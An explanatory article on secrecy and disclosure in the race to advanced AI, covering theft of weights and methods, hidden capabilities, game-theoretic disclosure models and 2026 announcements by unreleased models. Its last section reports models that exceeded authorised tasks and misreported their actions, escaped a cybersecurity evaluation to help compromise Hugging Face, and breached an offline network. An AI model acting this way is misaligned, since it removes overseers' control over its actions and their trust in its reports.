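# Secrecy and covert action in the race to advanced AI

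## What does it mean to develop AI in secret?

Developing AI in secret means keeping facts about the work from people who would act on them, such as competitors, foreign governments, regulators or the public. Complete secrecy is rare. A company can sell one model to millions of customers while concealing how it trained the next one or what that model can do. Governments announce AI programmes but withhold the details. Some actions against rivals, especially espionage, also depend on the victim not noticing.

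Much of the concern about this concealment comes from the idea of an *AI race*, a competition in which developers or states each gain from reaching a powerful AI system first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It might soon lead to systems far more capable than people, and some writers believe that the first country to get there could dominate the rest. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

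Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that the United States and China are racing yet. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and that secrecy and technology controls remain less extensive than in the nuclear arms race. They also think that China may feel compelled to race if enough people insist that a race is under way. Competition between companies is much easier to see than competition between states.

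### Who competes, and what they build with

A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains AI systems near the limit of current capability. American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Chinese ones include DeepSeek. A state can compete without training a model itself, by paying for the work or by controlling who gets the result. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* records that four American companies signed Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them less than three weeks later.

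Developing advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them, training data and skilled researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

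Developing an AI model produces a set of numbers called the *model weights*. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts these weights until the model performs well. Anyone who copies all the weights has the model. In *lock down the labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a finished model as "a large file on a computer", which is why theft worried him so much.

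*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models stronger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls them "algorithmic insights" and includes techniques for every stage, from designing the network to running the finished model more cheaply. The study reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer still using last year's methods would need almost three times the computing power to match a rival that had kept up.

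Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, without doing any research. Someone who steals a training method must still train a model, but can use the method in every model they train afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A rival that had obtained this technique before it was published would have had an advantage in each later generation of its own models. A thief can also work out some of the training methods from a copy of the weights.

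Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and researchers' heads, while a weight file can sit on a few secured servers. Experts at RAND's workshop for the study said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

### Five things that can be hidden

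A developer can conceal its inputs, its methods, the capability it has reached, its intentions, and its acts against others. These are worth distinguishing because hiding one does little to hide the rest.

*Inputs* are the chips, data centres, money, data and people that a project uses. Most of them are large or expensive. The verification measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) include monitoring purchases of chips and data-centre components, and tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or to the chips behind it. Outsiders can still misjudge inputs when a developer publishes only part of the picture. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and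 colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek had not lied, but its figure covered less than most readers had in mind.

*Methods* are the algorithmic secrets. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), developers increasingly leave them unpublished for commercial reasons. How long a method stays secret depends partly on whether outsiders can detect it in the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a subtle training trick may be invisible from outside, but competitors could notice and reverse-engineer the idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

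*Capability* is what the resulting models can do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal standard on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. People outside the company would have to wait months for that model. Capability is also the hardest of the five to state precisely. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that tests of what models can do are often inaccurate. So even when a developer conceals nothing, both the developer and its rivals may misjudge its position.

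*Intentions* are plans, such as to release a model or keep it for internal use, or to keep or break an agreement. The dispute over whether China is racing is largely about intentions. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not obviously talk or behave like a racer, "at any rate in public". Public behavior is somewhat weak evidence that China isn't racing, since a government that had decided to race secretly might look much the same.

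*Acts against others* include theft and sabotage. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Helen Toner (2026) listed cyber intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American firms' models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware designs or other hardware-related property. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 intrusion, since made public, in which a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. An attacker can therefore hide the act, the identity of whoever was behind it, or both.

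### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists draw a distinction that applies across this list. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) described two types of problem that arise when one person, the agent, makes a choice that affects another, the principal, and the two do not know the same things. In a *hidden-action* problem, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, as when a patient cannot check how diligent a doctor has been. In a *hidden-information* problem, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, as when a buyer of life insurance knows more than the insurer about the risk of dying young.

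The distinction between hidden information and hidden action also applies to rivals in a race, even though they are not principal and agent and neither sets the other's pay. Hidden information is a fact about a competitor that others cannot observe, such as that a company has just trained a model far better than anything on the market and told only its staff. Hidden action is something a competitor does that others cannot observe when it happens, such as a government continuing prohibited work at a secret site after signing an agreement to restrict AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out a group of methods for detecting such work. Hidden action often produces hidden information. Once the secret work succeeds, the government has a capability that the other signatories do not know about.

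Arrow required that the agent's action influence the outcome without fully determining it, because otherwise the principal could work out the action from the outcome. AI development usually meets this condition. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model close to the best American ones. The release shows how capable the company has become, but not whether it stole a method, used distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), or relied on its own researchers' good ideas. Toner warned the Senate against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft alone.

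### Secret from whom?

A project can also be secret from some people and not others. A company's staff and officials in its own government may know about a project that competitors only suspect and voters do not know about, so calling it "secret" means little without saying from whom.

The smallest group that knows a secret is inside the company, and it may not include every employee. The main principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security scheme is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of a secret that their job requires. A somewhat larger group knows about what the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, calls "undisclosed models". These are newly trained systems that only a company's own staff know about and can use, and in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of the public frontier. The institute describes such models as universal in the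 industry, so competitors can assume that a leading company has one, but they do not know how good it is.

The public knew that OpenAI's mathematics model existed and what its most impressive result was, but could not try the model, and outside researchers could not examine it for weaknesses.

Governments often know about AI work that is hidden from their citizens. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as ad hoc. A month later, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The news site The Intercept had sued to obtain the records, and the lawsuit gave the public access to information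 that the Pentagon and the companies already had.

Governments do not always know what AI companies are developing. AI Frontiers described American policymakers in 2025 as unable to track the capabilities emerging inside private companies. Through espionage, a foreign intelligence service can even learn a company's methods before the company's own government does. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that an earlier cyberattack had compromised its systems.

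People who rely on public sources are in the weakest position. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that they probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, based on running 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI competition.

### Why unseen progress matters in a race

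If being first is worth far more than being second, a competitor that learns late of a rival's advance may have no time to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay in a mathematical model of competing AI firms. It assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become observable, and begin to produce profit and risk, only after a lag. The assumption about risk is probably too optimistic. AI Frontiers points out that internal AI models increasingly have access to a company's code and training systems, where a faulty or sabotaged model could do damage before any release.

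Analysts use models of this sort to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. For example, two developers, A and B, might each choose between testing their next model carefully and rushing. The payoffs here are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
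| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by rushing, so A does better by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by rushing, so A does better by rushing. The same is true for B. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both rush. Both developers would prefer the first, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

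Now suppose that A cannot see what B is doing and believes that B is careful with probability *p*. Testing carefully gives A an average payoff of 4*p*. Rushing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Care is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will rush, even if B is in fact being careful and A would have been careful too had it seen B's work. This result depends on the payoffs. If A's payoff from rushing while B is careful were 5 instead of 3, A would do better to rush whatever it believed about B, and seeing B's work would not change its choice.

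## Why do developers and governments conceal AI work, and when do they reveal it?

Leading AI companies used to publish much of what they discovered. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with the source code. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI's stated reasons, quoted in The Verge, were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

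Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune magazine that the company kept quiet primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", as Kahn reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (2023). He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. In *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a recording that Stanford eCorner published the next month, an interviewer asked him whether safety or money had driven the decision. Sutskever answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason.

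### Keeping methods from imitators

Any number of people can use an idea without using it up. This is good for society but a problem for the company that paid to discover the idea, because competitors can copy a published method for much less than it cost to find. Bostrom connects this to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that temporary monopoly profits give firms a reason to innovate. A firm can protect an idea with a patent, but then it has to publish the idea. Keeping the idea secret avoids this, but only works until someone else finds the same method.

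Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The paper helped others build such models, including OpenAI's GPT series, according to Albergotti (2024) in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. After ChatGPT's success, Google began letting researchers publish only once the company had used their findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. By early 2024, Albergotti wrote, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether.

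A company that publishes an idea keeps some of its lead because, as Bostrom points out, others need time and effort to copy and implement it. Concealment is therefore most valuable when imitators could catch up quickly.

### Protecting the model from theft and copying

Secrecy helps a company that doesn't release its model weights protect them from theft, by limiting how many people know where the weights are and how to reach them. Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that outside evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (October 2026). The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once.

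Competitors can distil a model using only the answers that paying customers receive, so guarding the weights does not prevent it. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing information on how to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. A model that outsiders cannot query is much harder to distil, so a company has a commercial reason to delay releasing even a harmless model.

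### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Some information is dangerous no matter who gets it. In the Stanford recording, Sutskever said that publishing a model was great while its capability was low, because it kept the builders from concentrating power. He thought that publishing more capable models would at some point become obviously irresponsible. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including doing the paperwork, finding the premises and hiring technicians.

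Anthropic gave a more immediate reason in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos Preview model to a small group of partner companies. Its testers had found that the model could discover and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic hoped the partners would use it to find flaws in their own systems before hackers did. This kind of secrecy gives defenders time to repair flaws, so the case for it weakens as they repair them.

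### Avoiding regulators, lawsuits and public opposition

Avoiding government control is the hardest motive to document, because a company that hides something from a regulator has good reason to keep quiet about it. Bostrom explains how this motive could arise. If a company is open about what its models can do, a government can see when and where it would need to step in to take control of them, so a company that fears a takeover has a reason to hide its capabilities. Publishing its science and code, however, could make a takeover harder, because it spreads AI development among many organisations and countries and leaves less for any one government to seize.

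Bostrom also describes people who would prefer experts to make the decisions. They worry that public debate about advanced AI could hold up useful technology, as they believe it did with genetically modified crops in Europe, so they might disclose information only to selected audiences. The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason not to list everything in their training data, because a full list would make it easier for copyright owners to check whether their work is there. This may or may not have contributed to OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's data.

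### Surprising a rival without provoking one

Governments hid military technology long before companies hid AI. Some capabilities may become useless once an enemy learns of them, whereas a new tank would still work. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these "clandestine capabilities". In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. A collection of undisclosed software flaws is similar, since the software's owner can repair any flaw it learns about.

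States may also want to keep rivals uncertain about their overall strength. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that build up their forces and then bargain in a crisis. Neither has any private information at the start. They find that in a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to make the other uncertain about how much it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war. For example, a rival that knows exactly how strong a state is can offer it just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. If the rival is unsure, it may offer more to be safe, but it may also offer too little and end up in a war.

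A state may also hide a project because it fears attack. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a theory he developed with Alexandre Debs about military investments that would cause a large and rapid shift in power. If rivals could see such an investment, they would attack before it paid off. The state knows this and doesn't invest, so there is peace. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state has invested. A government that expected others to attack its AI project would have the same reason to build in secret, and rivals who understood this might act on suspicion alone. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

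Secrecy might also keep rivals from racing for as long as the secret holds, since they will not hurry to match an advance they don't know about. But a government that discovers a rival's project late could reasonably wonder what else it has missed, and may react more strongly than it would have to an announcement.

### What companies gain by revealing their work

Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. Bostrom thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Companies that want to hire them therefore have a selfish reason to be open. Albergotti describes large technology companies attracting academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. When the companies later told staff to keep results secret, they gave up some of this advantage in hiring. Publishing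 also adds to a project's prestige and lets its managers compare its research with work elsewhere.

Developers reveal some results because customers and investors need a reason to believe in a product. OpenAI publicised GPT-4 by publishing its scores on a simulated bar exam and other tests, but withheld how it had built the model. Its earlier silence had let rumours about GPT-4 grow so extravagant that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in January 2023 that people were "begging to be disappointed".

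Competition can also push a company towards openness. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" over open source, as Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*. He added that not everyone at the company agreed.

Openness can also reassure rivals. Bostrom argues that a developer will feel less pressure to put speed before safety if it expects to share in the benefits when someone else wins. He suggests that developers be open about their goals and governance, own shares in one another and pledge to collaborate. A pledge that a company can easily withdraw is much less reassuring, and OpenAI's retreat from openness probably made such pledges harder to believe.

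### When does a firm announce a partial success?

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models this choice mathematically. Two firms work on a two-step project, and neither knows whether the first step is possible. If it is, a firm working on it succeeds at rate *H*, so its chance of success in a very short time is *H* multiplied by that time. Work on the first step costs *c* per unit of time, and a firm can quit without the other noticing.

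A firm that solves the first step can disclose the solution and collect a reward *p*₁, or half of it if the other firm has secretly solved the step too. Disclosure also gives the other firm the solution. Both then work on the second step, each succeeding at rate *μ*, and the first to finish gets *p*₂. The firm can instead keep its solution secret and start the second step alone.

Song and Zhao prove that the game has only one equilibrium in which both firms follow the same plan. A firm discloses an early success, hides a later one, and quits if it has found nothing after long enough. Early on, the other firm has plenty of time to solve the first step itself, so waiting puts *p*₁ at risk. Later, the other firm is close to giving up, and disclosure would bring it back into the competition. The period in which firms hide a success has the length

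ln[*H*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁*H* − *p*₂*μ*)] / (*H* + *μ*).

In their example, *H* is 1, *μ* is 0.5, *p*₁ is 1, *p*₂ is 0.2 and the cost, *c*, is 0.8. Both firms start out 80 per cent confident that the first step is possible. They disclose any success before time 0.103, hide any success between 0.103 and 0.294, and then quit. If *c* falls to 0.2, the two times become 1.346 and 1.537. The firms keep trying for much longer, but the period of hiding still lasts 0.191, because the formula for its length doesn't include the cost or the firms' initial confidence.

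Firms hide their success for much longer when the final reward is larger. If *p*₂ rises from 0.2 to 1 in the low-cost case, the period of hiding grows to about 0.92. Firms never disclose if *p*₂*μ* is at least *p*₁*H*, which here means that the final reward is at least twice the first. A firm that hides its success risks losing half of *p*₁ at rate *H*, because the other firm may also solve the first step. In return, it gains half of *p*₂ at rate *μ*, because it may finish the project before the other firm has started the second step.

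Developers who expect enormous rewards from powerful AI, and much smaller ones from publishing a step towards it, are in the same position as the firms in the model that never disclose. The model does not fit AI companies exactly, because they can also sell a product based on a secret method or announce a result without explaining it. Both options make it even easier to keep the method secret.

A firm might announce progress to make its rivals give up. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, examines how competitors react to such news, although in its model the organiser of the contest decides when to release it. News that someone has completed the first of two stages has an *encouragement effect*, because it shows that the stage is possible. It also has a *competition effect*, because everyone else learns that they are behind.

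Suppose that effort costs *c* per unit of time, that competitors complete the first stage at rate *λ* and the second at rate *μ*, and that *r* measures how much less they value later rewards. The leader keeps working if the final prize is at least *c*/*μ*. The competitor who is behind keeps working only if the prize is at least

(*c*/*μ*)(1 + (2*μ* + *r*)/*λ*).

If *c* is 1, *λ* is 2, *μ* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1, the leader needs a prize of at least 2 to stay in the race, and the other competitor needs at least 3.1. An announcement drives the other competitor out only if the prize is between these amounts. In an AI race, the prize may look so large that nobody leaves. Google stayed in after ChatGPT appeared. Fox Business reported that the chatbot caught Google off guard and that the company then sped up its product launches, which is closer to the encouragement effect.

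Bimpikis and colleagues also find that a contest organiser can do better by saying nothing until a set date and then revealing any progress. If progress is announced continuously, competitors can see that nobody has succeeded yet and lose hope sooner. The silent period always beats continuous announcements when the organiser spends the same amount on prizes and the final prize is just large enough to keep both competitors working. It beats permanent silence if the second stage is very slow and competitors start out doubtful that the first is possible. Prizes for partial progress help because they give competitors a reason to report it. Netflix's contest to improve its recommendation algorithm by 10 per cent offered the first progress prize for a 1 per cent improvement.

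### When does a state show a secret capability?

A weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, described his department's approach as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Green and Long conclude that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it with another, and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

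Their 2017 article gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, possibly including those that controlled nuclear forces. The advantage was unusual and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. The disclosure also exposed Soviet lies about the attack.

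States can sometimes show that something works without showing how. Green and Long think that the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real while feeding it misleading details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly says that a navy can convince others that its long-range missile can hit distant ships while keeping the technical data secret. He also warns that a weapon too secret to practise with may perform badly in war. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, says that partial disclosure can also be used to make a rival spend money on defences against a capability it only partly understands.

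By Green and Long's reasoning, a government should usually hide an AI system's list of unrepaired flaws in enemy software, because an enemy that learns of the flaws can fix them. The government risks less by announcing that the system is good at mathematics or planning, since knowing this gives an enemy no easy defence. The main danger is imitation, because a rival learns from the announcement what is possible and perhaps worth stealing.

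### Short-run and long-run effects of openness

The motives so far concern what a company or government gains for itself. Bostrom asks whether openness is good for the world, and his answer depends on the time frame. In the short run, publishing code and methods lets more people use them at little cost, which he expects to do more good than harm. Over a somewhat longer period, a rule forcing all developers to publish might weaken their incentive to invest in research. A single developer that chooses to be more open, however, would probably speed up progress.

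His main long-run worry is a closer race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose making an advanced AI safe takes six months of work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one in a close race may lose its lead to someone less careful. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one would go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

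In the long run, openness also makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself, and it lets outside researchers look for dangers. Bostrom suspects that outsiders help more with safety than with capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do.

He therefore favours openness about safety techniques and goals, but is more doubtful about sharing code and scientific methods. He considers a policy of publishing at first and stopping once the race becomes dangerous, but points out that a company free to stop later has not really promised to share anything. OpenAI roughly followed this policy, though according to Sutskever its first reasons for closing were commercial.

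### Can an outsider tell a safety motive from a commercial one?

A company's own explanation for its secrecy is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that hides its methods for profit can still cite safety, and both reasons may be sincere. Outsiders can learn more from cases where profit and safety would lead a company to act differently.

Some withheld information is useful to competitors but not to people who want to cause harm. Kahn reported that OpenAI withheld the number of chips it had used for GPT-4 and the model's carbon footprint. These figures could help a rival estimate what the model had cost, but would be little use for making a weapon. OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-4, although people could still manipulate the model into explaining how to make improvised chemical weapons. The company might reply that details of the training could help others build a version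 with no safeguards. Even so, its choices fit Sutskever's statement that competition was the main reason for secrecy.

The timing of publication can also indicate why a developer kept work secret. Google's 2023 policy allowed publication once the company had used a finding in its products, which is a commercial condition. If Google had been worried about misuse, waiting until someone had developed a defence would have made more sense.

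Anthropic's motive for limiting access to Mythos Preview is harder to judge. The company described a specific danger and gave the model to organisations that could reduce it, as it would if its motive were safety. But the model was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products, so it may have given up little revenue by limiting access. Limiting access also made the model harder to distil. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected companies to hold back their best models because of a combination of limited computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety. A wider release after the partner organisations had repaired the flaws would support the safety explanation, though it could also mean that Anthropic had obtained more chips.

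An evaluator with access to the hidden material could settle more of these questions, if the company let it report what it found. Reuters' sources said that as recently as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said that information a company considers a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports but normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Readers who learn of such redactions would also need the evaluator to say whether the missing material affected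 its judgement of the model's safety.

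## What do AI developers keep hidden today?

The public learns about unreleased AI models mainly when a company announces what one of them has done. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such announcements in 2026, mostly about mathematics. The announcements include enough dates and details to compare some unreleased models with the ones on sale at the time.

### Results from unreleased models

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere can be smoothly reshaped into one. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) credits the work to an unreleased internal model.

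Four days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers about lattices, many-dimensional grids of points that underlie some of the newest encryption methods. The findings came from an internal Claude research model, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Before publishing, Anthropic showed drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government, as NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported. Outsiders spent several days speculating that AI companies had found a way to break modern cryptography.

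OpenAI had already made several announcements of this kind. In May 2026 an internal model improved on a geometric construction by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for decades, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. In August the company credited ten results to an internal version of Astra, its next major model. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists the results, which range from sphere packing to group theory. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

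On the day OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra, it already had at least one better model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it set groups of AI agents running on this model to work on famous unsolved problems. About 88 hours later, one group proved that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

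| Announced | Result | Model | Could the public use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experimental OpenAI model | No, and OpenAI planned no release for months |
| August 2026 | Ten research results in mathematics and computer science | Internal version of Astra | About a month later |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI model still in training | No |
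| 30 November 2026 | Four papers on lattices | Internal Claude research model | No |
| 4 December 2026 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | No |

### How large is the gap?

The gap between internal and public models can mean a delay or a difference in capability. The delay is easier to estimate. For Astra, it was about a month from the ten results to the release. It was probably longer for the olympiad model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), an OpenAI researcher said that a release by the end of 2025 was possible, which would have made the delay about five months. The America First Policy Institute's early 2026 estimate of two months lies between the two. These delays are minimums if the company had the model for some time before announcing what it could do. The lag seems to vary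 a good deal from one model to the next, though *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats it as fixed.

If a company always has a better model in training, the public stays behind the company's best work even when the delay before each release is short.

The difference in capability is much harder to measure. On 1 September OpenAI officials described Astra as significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. A week later the company described its newest internal model as significantly more capable than Astra. Neither description included a figure, so nobody outside the company can tell which improvement was larger.

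The mathematical results don't settle this either, because they depend on how much a company spends and which problems it tries. thezvi notes that two publicly available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had both proved one of Astra's ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. So at least one of these problems had gone unsolved because nobody had thought to ask a public model.

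OpenAI spent far more on Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced about 130 billion tokens. Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). No one can tell from the proof alone how much of the success came from a better model and how much from this spending. To find out, someone would have to give both models the same problems and the same budget, which OpenAI could do at any time but outsiders can't.

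### Models that became known through cancellations and accidents

Companies also have models that they never release. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and had sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", and that the bar is particularly high for models released to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that a model can fall short of the bar for release and still be good enough for employees to use.

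People found out about another OpenAI model because it helped compromise Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The unnamed model, which was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI later called it an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

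A third case came on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a weakness in the network and reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. It may or may not have been the model that solved Navier–Stokes, so outsiders cannot count OpenAI's internal models with confidence, let alone rank them.

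The hidden work that the public learns about is a biased sample, because companies mostly announce successes. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that they rarely disclose the approaches that failed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI's Noam Brown admitted that Astra had failed to solve other major problems, but did not name them. Mathematics is probably overrepresented too. A proof makes a good advertisement because readers can check it without access to the model, and it gives competitors little help in building one. Hidden models may be much less impressive at work that is harder to check.

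Accidents reveal a different set of models, but only if someone notices the accident and the company reports it. The public may never learn of a model that writes good code for the company's engineers and never breaks into anything. The known cases are also nearly all American, which reflects which companies make announcements and which ones journalists can question more than whether Chinese developers have internal models of their own.

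Even a completed result can stay private. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Nature, says that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained results similar to OpenAI's on four-dimensional spheres and decided not to publish them. Journalists might never have asked about his results if OpenAI had not published its own.

Competitors hear more than the public does, but what they hear can be wrong. OpenAI began its mathematical effort after a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. It came to believe that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. When it contacted them with its own finished proof, it learned that they had instead solved a related problem about fluids without friction.

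Buckmaster asked publicly whether OpenAI had benefited from private work that the two had stored in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that nobody had looked at their data for this purpose. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. The dispute shows that researchers who want to keep a result from an AI company may be using that company's tools to produce it.

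### Why does it matter how companies use models internally?

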